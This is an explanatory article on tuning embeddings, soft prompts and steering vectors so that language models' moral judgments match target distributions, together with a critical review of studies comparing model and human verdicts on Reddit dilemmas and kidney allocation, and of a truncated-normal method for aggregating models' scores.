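# Tuning embeddings so that a language model's moral judgments match a target distribution

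## What does it mean to tune an embedding toward a distribution of moral judgments?

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time, using billions of numerical weights that its developers set by training it on large amounts of writing. It answers moral questions by the same process. Tuning an embedding toward a distribution of moral judgments means adjusting a small number of the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that the model computes with, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until its answers to moral questions show a chosen spread, called the target distribution. The target might be a population's split on a dilemma, such as 70 per cent who find an action acceptable and 30 per cent who do not. It might also come from the pooled verdicts of several other models.

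Developers more often shape a model's values by changing its weights. They train it on example answers, or they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train it to produce the preferred kind (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that these preference methods fit a model to an average preference and treat disagreement among people as noise. On a contested moral question, one may want to preserve that disagreement. Retraining also requires storing a full copy of the model for each population, whereas a few tuned vectors take up almost no space and an operator can swap one set for another.

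### From a dilemma to a probability

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people from Asia and ten from Europe to judge a case from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A man had lived with his fiancée for five years when she took a temporary job abroad and broke up with him. She expected him to keep her cat. Her stay has now been extended by eight months, she cannot take the cat, and he does not want it. Participants judged his behaviour under deontology, which evaluates acts by rules and duties, and under utilitarianism, which evaluates them by total benefit. Under both theories, the Asian group judged his behaviour immoral and the European group judged it acceptable. The pooled judgment of four language models was that it was immoral.

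Suppose someone puts the case to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and asks for a one-word verdict according to deontology. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A common word is usually a single token, while rarer words are split into several. The older Llama 2 models, for example, split "deontology" into "de", "ont" and "ology".

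Each token's embedding is a row in a large table, and in this model each row holds 4,096 numbers. The software replaces every token with its row. Context has had no effect at this stage, so "cat" has the same embedding here as it would in a veterinary manual.

The embeddings then pass through 32 layers of computation. For each token, every layer computes a new vector of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. In later layers, the vector for "cat" can therefore carry information from earlier in the text, such as whose cat it is and who promised what.

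At the end of the prompt, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a weight matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose "acceptable" gets 0.56, "unacceptable" gets 0.24, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. Counting only the two verdicts, the probability of "acceptable" is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. If an answer spans several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) does this for "umbrella", which is split into "um" and "brella".

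The 0.70 is the probability of a word, but there are other ways to read out a judgment. Yuan and colleagues had each model write down an acceptability score from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable). They instructed the model to represent a wide range of people's thoughts and to estimate how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral, so the score is partly a guess about other people. To tune a model, they added a small output layer that produces the two probabilities directly.

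### Where the vectors can change

Someone can optimise vectors at three places between the text and the verdict while the model's weights stay frozen, meaning that they are used in every calculation but never changed. The procedure is much the same in each place. An optimisation run feeds moral questions through the model and measures how far the output is from the target. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate whether raising or lowering each trainable number would narrow the gap, moves each number slightly in that direction, and starts again.

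Yuan and colleagues tuned the embeddings of chosen words, the names of moral theories. The embedding table is part of the model's weights, so to leave the original weights unchanged, they added new tokens that began as copies of the old ones and trained only the copies. The tuning has an effect only when the prompt contains a tuned word.

A **soft prompt** is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the embeddings of a question. The same vectors affect every question they precede, and they need not match those of any real words. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues, 2025) used ten such vectors to move models toward national value profiles.

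The learned vector can enter the model partway through, in the hidden states of one or more layers. A vector added to the hidden states as the model runs is called a steering vector.

The size of each intervention follows from the width of the model. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a word that splits into three tokens, the counts are these:

| What is learned | Vectors | Trainable numbers | Share of 8 billion |
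|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of one three-token word | 3 | 12,288 | 0.00015% |
| Soft prompt of ten vectors | 10 | 40,960 | 0.0005% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 1 | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| A separate steering vector at all 32 layers | 32 | 131,072 | 0.0016% |

The first row leaves out the extra output layer that Yuan and colleagues trained alongside the words.

A small set of learned numbers can change a large model's behaviour in much the same way as an ordinary prompt, which changes the model's answer without changing any of its weights. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) give the example of a model that becomes much more likely to produce "Obama" when "Barack" comes first. Instead of writing the context, they learned it as vectors at every layer. With 0.1 per cent as many trainable parameters, this came close to full retraining at turning data tables into sentences. A few months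 later, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept only the vectors at the input, which are called a soft prompt. In an 11-billion-parameter model, this performed as well as retraining all the weights on a set of English comprehension tasks.

Where a vector is inserted affects what it can do. Li and Liang argue that free vectors at the input are strictly more expressive than any wording, since wording has to use the embeddings of real tokens. Vectors at every layer are more expressive still, because an input vector can influence the upper layers only through the lower ones. But more freedom doesn't always help. When Li and Liang optimised the layer vectors directly, training became unstable and performance dropped slightly. They instead generated the vectors during training by passing a smaller matrix through a large auxiliary network,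 which they could discard afterwards.

This tuning requires access to the inside of the model. Companies that offer a model over the internet normally accept only text, and a vector that lies between those of actual words can't be written as text. Outsiders therefore have to use open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, though the developer of a closed model could do the tuning in-house. Methods that skip the backward calculation still need this access. Masoud and colleagues improved their soft prompts by varying them and keeping the variants that scored best. Scoring the variants required only the model's answers, but they still had to insert the vectors at the input.

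The restriction has limited which models researchers have tuned. Masoud and colleagues worked with four downloadable models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues collected scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Moonshot and Llama models, but tuned only two of the Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### Three things that "collective" can mean

A distribution of judgments suggests a crowd, and researchers have put together a crowd out of language models in quite different ways.

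One way is to ask a single model the same question many times. A model draws each word according to its probabilities unless the operator switches the randomness off, so the model above would call the man's behaviour acceptable in about 70 runs out of 100. Jo generated 100 answers per question for open-ended quiz-show questions. For multiple-choice questions, he read the options' probabilities directly, which gives the same information without sampling.

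Yuan and colleagues define a collective judgment differently, as a model consensus. They combine several models' acceptability scores into one number for each dilemma, giving more weight to the more reliable models. A consensus of 0.70 is the estimated probability, given those scores, that the dilemma belongs in the "acceptable" class, not the share of any group that approves.

The third sense is a survey score. Masoud and colleagues put to each model the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede with 24 questions on values, each with five possible answers. Fixed formulas turn the answers into six national indices. The one for long-term orientation, for instance, is

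40 × (m13 − m14) + 25 × (m19 − m22) + C

where m13 is the mean answer to question 13, and so on, and C is a constant. In a human survey these are means over many respondents. Masoud and colleagues switched the randomness off, so each "mean" is a single answer from a single model. An index like this also hides how far people differ: a mean of 3 on a five-point question fits a country where everyone answers 3, and it fits one where half answer 1 and half answer 5.

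An invented example shows how much the three numbers can differ. Model A is the one that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.70 in the cat case.

- Over 100 runs, A returns "acceptable" about 70 times, a share of 0.70.
- Asked for acceptability scores, A writes 0.70, model B 0.50 and model C 0.30. Their plain average is 0.50.
- A small survey consists of five dilemmas about duties to other people, the cat among them. A gives its most probable verdict once for each, and the verdict is "acceptable" for the cat and for one other. The survey score is 2/5, or 0.40.

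Suppose that tuning lowers A's probability of "acceptable" for the cat to 0.55, that its written score falls with it, and that nothing else changes. The share of runs falls to 0.55 and the average of the three models to 0.45. The survey score stays at 0.40 because "acceptable" is still the likelier verdict. If the probability falls further, to 0.49, the survey score drops from 0.40 to 0.20. Optimising one of these numbers may therefore have little effect on another, or may change it in jumps.

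### Distributional alignment

Repeated sampling is the sense closest to the idea of matching a population. Sorensen and colleagues define a model as "distributionally pluralistic" with respect to a group of people if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give any particular response as the group is. Jo calls the same property distributional alignment and writes it as a quantity to minimise,

dist(Q(y | x), P(y | x))

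where x is the question, y an answer, P the spread of answers in the reference population, Q the spread in the model's output, and dist some measure of the distance between them, a choice with consequences of its own. One of the questions in his data, from a Pew Research Center panel in the United States, asks what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. Of the respondents 53.8 per cent chose "a top priority", 34.0 per cent "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2 per cent "a lower priority" and 3.9 per cent "should not be done". An aligned model would give the four options those probabilities. The question is political, but a moral dilemma with a known split of opinion has the same form.

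Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional alignment from two other ways a model can represent disagreement. An "Overton" pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of views the public considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A "steerably" pluralistic model faithfully adopts whatever perspective the user or operator specifies. If a population splits 70 to 30 over the man and the cat, a distributionally aligned model tells seven users in ten that he acted acceptably and the other three that he did not. An Overton model gives all ten users the case for each side, and would do the same if the split were 55 to 45, because it only has to cover the reasonable answers, not reflect how many people hold each one. A steerable model gives a strict deontologist's verdict to any user who requests it.

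Distributional alignment is therefore most useful when the model stands in for a population, for example when a researcher pilots a survey on it. Someone who asks the model for help with a decision gets only one answer drawn from the distribution. Sorensen and colleagues also note that the definition requires a population to be named in advance, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one. They add that a model that matches its population faithfully will express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Whether a moral adviser should aim for such a match is a separate question.

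Much of the work on tuned vectors has a slightly different goal from the one this definition describes. A soft prompt for Saudi Arabia or India makes a model answer as that country would on average, so *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists cultural alignment under steerable pluralism. Yuan and colleagues do have a target probability for each dilemma, but they take it from other models. Their target therefore meets Jo's definition, which allows any reference distribution, but not the original definition, which requires a group of people. Jo himself trains on the recorded answers of human respondents, question by question, by retraining the weights of a model with 1 billion parameters.

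## How far are models' moral judgments from people's, and how much can wording alone change?

Tuning embeddings is worthwhile only if a model's moral judgments are far from people's and a better prompt doesn't close the gap. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They compared ten models' verdicts with those of Reddit users on 1,618 dilemmas, then tried to bring the models closer by prompting alone. The first version of the paper, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), has the same main results but fewer checks.

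### The gap on everyday dilemmas

The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people judge personal conflicts. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept the replies that gave one of two verdicts, "not the asshole" (acceptable) or "you're the asshole" (unacceptable).

The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post without the forum's conventions, because models may have read similar threads in training and tend to side with whoever is telling the story. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and threw it out if any answer was yes. Only 7.2 per cent passed, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each.

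To check that the retellings kept the content, 100 people answered multiple-choice questions about the narrator, the issue and the disputed act. Half of the check used the original posts and half the retellings, and 86 to 92 per cent of answers about the retellings matched the most common answer about the originals. Retelling the posts also removed most of the models' bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when more than 90 per cent of commenters backed the narrator (a divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical distributions), but not when more than 90 per cent condemned the narrator (above 0.35). After the retelling, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14.

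Each model then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap for a dilemma is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that found the behaviour acceptable. If 60 per cent of commenters accept it and 90 per cent of the model's answers do, the gap is 0.30. These are the averages at temperature 1, where temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of words:

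| Source of the answers | Average gap |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |
| Personas, sampled age and gender | 0.29 |
| Personas, inferred from commenting history | 0.27 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 |

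In their text, Russo and colleagues give rounder figures of 0.25 for the OpenAI models and 0.28 for the Claude models, though their table implies a slightly higher figure for Claude. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, every gap was wider, from 0.29 to 0.41.

The last three rows show attempts to get more varied judgments from the models. For the first kind of persona, the prompt told the model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender, based on what commenters had disclosed about themselves. The second kind used commenters' age, gender and political leaning, estimated from the other forums they posted in. Neither did better than asking an OpenAI model directly. The panel sent each question to a randomly chosen model and pooled the answers. Pooling helps partly because some models lean towards "acceptable"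 and others lean the other way, so their biases cancel.

On these averages, the best single models barely improve on a model that ignores the dilemma and answers "acceptable" exactly half the time, or on one that always gives the majority's verdict. Both would miss by about 0.25, because the majority averages about 75 per cent of commenters. The dataset has 323 or 324 dilemmas in each of five bands of agreement, from 50–60 per cent of commenters on the same side up to 90–100 per cent.

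The models' judgments were close to people's where nearly all commenters agreed, and the gap widened as disagreement grew. In the most evenly split dilemmas, it reached about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the OpenAI models. When about half of the commenters approve, a gap of 0.34 means that a model gives the same verdict in about 84 answers out of 100, so the models tend to answer fairly consistently even where people are divided.

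Which way they lean is less certain. In the 2025 version, Russo and colleagues wrote that the dominant verdict was usually "acceptable", and that 63 per cent of all comments gave that verdict. The 2026 version omits the first statement and reports the 63 per cent for the opposite verdict.

### A narrower set of reasons

Each human or model verdict came with a short justification. Russo and colleagues used an existing language model to extract the values mentioned in these justifications, which produced 3,783 different expressions. They clustered these expressions and had five people revise the clusters, ending with 60 values such as autonomy, loyalty and child welfare.

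People and models share nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten make up 81.6 per cent of the models' value mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone accounts for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 per cent of people's. The models seldom mention many of the considerations that commenters raise less often, and the difference is largest on the dilemmas that divide people most.

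### Dynamic Moral Profiling

If people reach different verdicts because they weigh values differently, a model might reproduce their disagreement if each prompt tells it to weigh those values differently. Russo and colleagues call their version of this approach Dynamic Moral Profiling. It requires no access to the model's vectors and has four steps.

1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs in the commenters' justifications. The resulting frequencies are G₀.
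2. For each topic, draw a set of 60 shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. In their notation, Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). The draws centre on the overall frequencies, and a smaller α lets them stray further.
3. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, sample 32 value profiles from the shares for its topic. A profile contains a few values, for instance the three most prominent, with weights that add up to 1.
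4. Write each profile into a prompt that tells the model to judge the dilemma entirely by those weights, and count how many of the 32 verdicts are "acceptable".

In the case of the man and the cat, a profile dominated by animal welfare and loyalty might produce the judgment "unacceptable", while one dominated by autonomy might produce "acceptable".

Russo and colleagues set α to 10. Autonomy's share then averages 5.5 per cent across draws, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so topics can differ a great deal. The formula contains no data about any topic. One would normally add each topic's counts to αG₀ before drawing. They write that they "fit" the topic distributions, but they do not describe that step.

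The method cut the average gap from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8. The abstract's 64.3 per cent improvement in alignment is this relative reduction (63.6 from the rounded figures), not the share of dilemmas on which the model agrees with people. It is based on verdicts, although the introduction describes it as alignment with human values. The values moved less, as the top ten's share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent, still well above people's 35.2.

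The most striking result, a fall in the gap from 31 points to 5 on the most evenly split dilemmas, is the hardest to interpret. A model that always split its answers 50–50 would also miss by about 5 points there, and with about 32 answers on each side, sampling noise alone would usually produce a larger gap. The average over all dilemmas is better evidence that the profiles carry information, because a constant 50–50 split would miss by 25 points and the method missed by 8. Random variation in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, since the gap did not shrink when Russo and colleagues built profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

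Russo and colleagues built the profiles from the test dilemmas, computing value frequencies from all the human justifications in the dataset, including those attached to the verdicts they were trying to match. This is a mild form of leakage, because a profile doesn't reveal the verdict on any particular dilemma. They also compared five settings of α on the same dilemmas. The gap was 18.2 points at α = 1, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10, 11.6 at 20 and 14.2 at 50, so the headline figure comes from the best setting. The 2026 version adds a test on 300 further dilemmas from the same forum, which were not used to build the list of values. This test gives a fairer estimate of what the method achieves, and in it the gap fell from 24 points to 11, or by 54.2 per cent.

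A user who asks once sees only one of these 32 answers, so the researchers also merged several profiles into a single Overton-style reply. One hundred people each compared five merged replies with ordinary ones. They rated the merged replies 0.35 points more pluralistic on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6 per cent of the time. The reported p-value for that preference is 0.032, but random choices could easily produce a margin of 16 in 500 comparisons.

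### Firm answers where people hesitate

A dataset that keeps only two verdicts leaves out Reddit users who see fault on both sides or want more information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined hesitation directly. Models had to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and the 14 pairs came from an earlier study of human choices. Each model judged every pair 60 times at temperature 1.

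People gave the kidney to the less popular patient in 17.31 per cent of responses, while the models' rates ranged from 0.24 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people, though a single person might be just as consistent. They argue that a model's pattern of answers matters because a hospital or agency using it would apply the same system to every case.

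A second set of cases showed that models can differ from people in which patient they favour, as well as in how strongly they favour one. When one patient was better on every count, typically more than 90 per cent of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the case involved a trade-off that earlier research had found divisive, most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight to expected years of life gained, while people gave more to time spent waiting. Spreading a model's answers more evenly between the two patients would therefore not be enough to match people's judgments, because the answer the model favours is sometimes the minority one.

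The researchers then added a third option, to flip a coin. People chose it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Changing the weights helped more than changing the wording. Dickerson and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. After training, the best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 77 per cent of two-way choices, up from 58 per cent and about as well as a simple decision tree. When flipping a coin was also an option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent. The trained models started to flip coins, and their overall rate of indecision moved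 closer to people's, but over 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Do newer models come closer?

The models in the kidney study also date from 2024 and 2025, and include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 to 2.5, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. More recent measurements use other tests, so they can't update the 0.25 figure, but they give some idea of the direction of change.

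Models' moral judgments match people's well on clear cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short scenarios to people and to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three models chose the majority label from each scenario's three human annotators in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. Human annotators agreed with one another in 88.1 per cent of cases, and the three models agreed with one another in 91.2 per cent.

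The models' reasons matched people's less well. In the scenarios about everyday right and wrong, annotators could tick any of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both annotators ticked divided by the number at least one ticked. It averaged 0.42 between people, 0.69 between the three models and 0.35 between a person and a model. As on Reddit, the models resembled each other more than people did. Three annotators per item are too few to show how a population would divide.

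Contested cases are a harder test, and newer models seem to be more decisive on them than older ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. Each dilemma sets a moral rule, such as not killing, against a reason to break it. Earlier work had found models close to 50–50 on such dilemmas. Here, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule, and newer releases from most companies did so more consistently, often breaking it less than a quarter of the time.

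Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios and sorted the answers into rule-breaking, ambiguous and rule-following. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's category on half of the scenarios and the older GPT-4o mini on 65 per cent, but 20 scenarios are too few to rank models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more capable models deviate further from the average answers of a representative sample of US adults, though it used a small set of questions and its author calls the results preliminary. Neither result suggests that the gap closes by itself as models improve.

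### How far wording alone moves a verdict

A gap between a model's moral judgments and a population's is meaningful only if the model would give the same verdict when the case is worded differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in ways that preserved the conflict. Four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then assigned blame using five possible verdicts.

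Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered the verdict in 7.5 per cent of cases, about as often as the models contradicted themselves on an unchanged text. Changing the narrative voice, for instance by telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Morally irrelevant changes to the instructions had a still larger effect. Verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time across versions that differed in whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and in whether the instructions appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions).

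Given these findings, some of the gap measured on Reddit posts may come from the change from first to third person rather than from a difference in moral views. Commenters judged first-person posts, while the models judged retellings, and the examples that Russo and colleagues print are in the third person. They checked that readers understood the retellings in the same way, but did not ask anyone to judge them.

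The problem persists in the latest models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. He asked each question in opposite forms, such as whether the model approves of an act and whether it opposes it. A consistent respondent who says yes to one says no to the other. He scored yes-no bias from −1 (always "no", however the question is worded) to +1 (always "yes").

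Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off scored −0.91. Huang also varied the order of the options, which let him attribute −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08 and would have passed the usual check. But when he replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, he found a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Every configuration he tested had at least one such bias. Claude Opus 5 had almost none at its maximum reasoning setting, but several with reasoning off.

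Numerical ratings were much more stable. When Huang varied the wording of requests for acceptability ratings on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, each model's position on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. Free-text decisions, classified by a second model, ranked the dilemmas in much the same order as the ratings did. This is a reason to optimise acceptability scores, like those Yuan and colleagues collected, rather than one-word verdicts, since a vector tuned on "yes" and "no" could reach its target by changing the model's preference for a word.

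## How are several judgments combined into one target?

Models often give different acceptability scores to the same dilemma, so tuning a model toward their consensus first requires combining the scores into one number. Yuan and colleagues do this with a statistical method that estimates each model's reliability from the scores themselves.

The study used 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The original posts averaged 449 tokens and some exceeded 7,000, so GPT-4o mini summarised each in at most 150 tokens. Every model then read the summary and scored how acceptable the behaviour was under each of five moral theories. These were deontology, utilitarianism, justice (whether the behaviour treats people equally and gives them what they deserve), virtue (whether a virtuous person would do it) and commonsense (whether most people intuitively accept it). An answer of "60% moral, 40% immoral"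 gives a score of 0.6. The method combines the models' scores separately for each theory.

### Estimating verdicts and reliability together

The right verdicts and the reliability of each model are both unknown, and each is needed to estimate the other. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating both together in 1979. They were working with patient records, where several doctors may record different things and nobody knows the true answer. Their method starts with a rough guess at the answers and estimates how often each doctor departs from it. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the doctors who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This is an example of expectation-maximisation.

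Dawid and Skene's method handles categories such as "yes" and "no". Yuan and colleagues adapted the idea to scores between 0 and 1. They assume that each dilemma has a hidden label under each theory, either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (immoral), and that a model's score is a random draw from a bell curve that depends on this label:

- if the label is 1, score ~ TN(μ₁, σ₁²)
- if the label is 0, score ~ TN(μ₀, σ₀²)

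Each model has its own four parameters. The μ values locate the centres of its two curves and the σ values give their widths. TN stands for a truncated normal distribution, which is an ordinary bell curve with everything below 0 and above 1 cut off. The remaining part is scaled up so that its total probability is 1 again:

f(a) = N(a; μ, σ²) / [Φ((1 − μ)/σ) − Φ((0 − μ)/σ)]

Here a is the score, N is the ordinary normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The denominator is the share of the original curve that lies between 0 and 1.

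The first step in each round (the expectation step) uses Bayes' rule to calculate γ, the probability that a dilemma's label is "acceptable":

γ = p₁ ∏ f₁(aₘ) / [p₁ ∏ f₁(aₘ) + p₀ ∏ f₀(aₘ)]

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the densities of all the models' scores, where f₁ denotes the "acceptable" curves and f₀ the "immoral" ones. Yuan and colleagues set the prior probabilities p₁ and p₀ to 0.5 for every dilemma. Multiplying the densities is correct only if the models' errors are independent given the label.

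The second step (maximisation) updates each model's parameters, using γ as a weight:

μ₁ = Σ γa / Σ γ

σ₁² = Σ γ(a − μ₁)² / Σ γ

The updates for μ₀ and σ₀² use 1 − γ instead. The sums run over all dilemmas and all five theories, so a model gets the same reliability parameters for deontology as for justice, even if it handles one much better than the other. Yuan and colleagues start every model at μ₀ = 0.2 and μ₁ = 0.8. They stop after 1,000 rounds, or sooner if no parameter changes by more than a millionth.

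These updates are the ordinary weighted mean and variance, which give the best fit for a complete bell curve but not for a truncated one. Cutting off the left tail, for example, leaves a curve whose average is above μ. An exact update would find the μ and σ whose truncated curve has the observed mean and variance. Without it, the usual guarantee that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next doesn't strictly hold. The practical effect is probably small here. Among the four models in the main experiment, the largest gap between μ and the truncated curve's average is in GPT-3.5's "immoral" curve, where μ₀ is 0.274 and the average is about 0.289. For the other curves, the gap is below 0.002.

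### When every model gives the same score

The table shows the parameters that Yuan and colleagues estimated for these four models before any tuning. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, calculated from those parameters. This ratio is how many times more probable a score is if the dilemma is acceptable than if it is immoral.

| Model | μ₁ (σ₁) | μ₀ (σ₀) | Ratio for a score of 0.5 | Ratio for a score of 0.6 |
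|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 (0.143) | 0.373 (0.127) | 1.29 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.658 (0.129) | 0.418 (0.140) | 0.61 | 2.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 (0.147) | 0.274 (0.159) | 2.71 | 7.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.529 (0.158) | 0.401 (0.135) | 1.10 | 2.29 |

If all four models give a dilemma a score of 0.6, the ratios multiply to about 179, and with equal priors the consensus is 179 / (179 + 1), or 0.994. If all four give 0.5, the product is 2.35 and the consensus is 0.70. If all four give 0.4, the consensus is 0.03. A fairly small change in the scores, from 0.4 to 0.6, therefore moves the consensus from near-certainty in one direction to near-certainty in the other.

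The method interprets each score relative to the model's usual scores, so a 0.5 can count for or against acceptability. GPT-3.5 averages only 0.27 on dilemmas that the method classifies as immoral, so a 0.5 from it is evidence of acceptability. GPT-4o mini tends to give higher scores, so a 0.5 from it is slight evidence against acceptability. This is an advantage over a plain average, which would treat the two scores as equivalent.

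The result is nevertheless an odd target for anyone who wants a model to reproduce a spread of opinion. The question in the prompt was how the public would see the behaviour. If four models correctly estimate that 60 per cent of people approve, the matching distribution is 60 to 40, but the method returns 99.4 to 0.6. A model tuned to that target would almost never express the minority's view. The consensus measures confidence in a label, so it becomes more extreme as more models lean the same way, even if each leans only slightly.

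The consensus also depends on which models are included. When Yuan and colleagues added a fifth model, Moonshot, the other models' parameters moved by at most 0.005. But Moonshot, like GPT-4o mini, tends to give high scores, so a score of 0.5 from Moonshot is evidence against acceptability. With the five-model parameters, a unanimous score of 0.5 gives a consensus of 0.61 instead of 0.70.

Yuan and colleagues write that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and present the consensus as a reference rather than the truth. But their formula assigns every dilemma one of two labels and treats differences between models as noise around that label. An average weighted by reliability would avoid this, since it stays at 0.6 when every score is 0.6. Pooling the verdicts, as Russo and colleagues do with their panel of models, would also avoid it.

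### A test with a random annotator

To test whether the method can handle a bad model, Yuan and colleagues added a simulated annotator that scores each dilemma 0 or 1 at random. They used the F1 score to measure how well each model's verdicts agreed with the consensus. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines two proportions: how many of the dilemmas a model rates acceptable are also acceptable under the consensus, and how many of the consensus's acceptable dilemmas the model also rates acceptable.

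When the consensus was a plain average, the random annotator lowered GPT-4o mini's F1 for deontology from 76.6 to 57.9 and Claude's from 70.2 to 57.3. The random annotator agreed with the average better than any of the real models did under all five theories, with F1 scores between 72.0 and 81.5.

The reason is that real models mostly give scores near the middle of the scale. In an average of five scores, a random 0 or 1 adds either 0 or 0.2. When the four real models average between 0.375 and 0.625, the random score alone determines whether the result falls above or below 0.5.

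With the truncated-normal method, the real models' F1 scores changed by at most 0.07 points, and the random annotator's ranged from 41.8 to 55.6. The random annotator's zeros and ones are about equally common among acceptable and immoral dilemmas, so its two curves are nearly identical. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it barely affects the product.

The test shows that the method can discount an annotator whose answers carry no information, but not that the consensus is right, because F1 here measures agreement with the method's own output. A plain average is also a weak baseline when the bad annotator uses only the extremes of the scale. In a majority vote among the same five, the random annotator would change the result only when the other four were tied. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with majority voting, and they acknowledge testing few alternatives.

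### Errors that models share

Random errors are the easiest to detect. If most of the models make the same mistake, the labels repeat it and those models appear reliable. A model that disagrees gets overlapping curves and loses influence, even if its judgments are closer to what people think. The method can't distinguish a shared mistake from correct agreement because it uses no human judgments.

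Research on models as evaluators suggests that they often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They report stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

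Both figures follow from a standard formula for the effective number of judges,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

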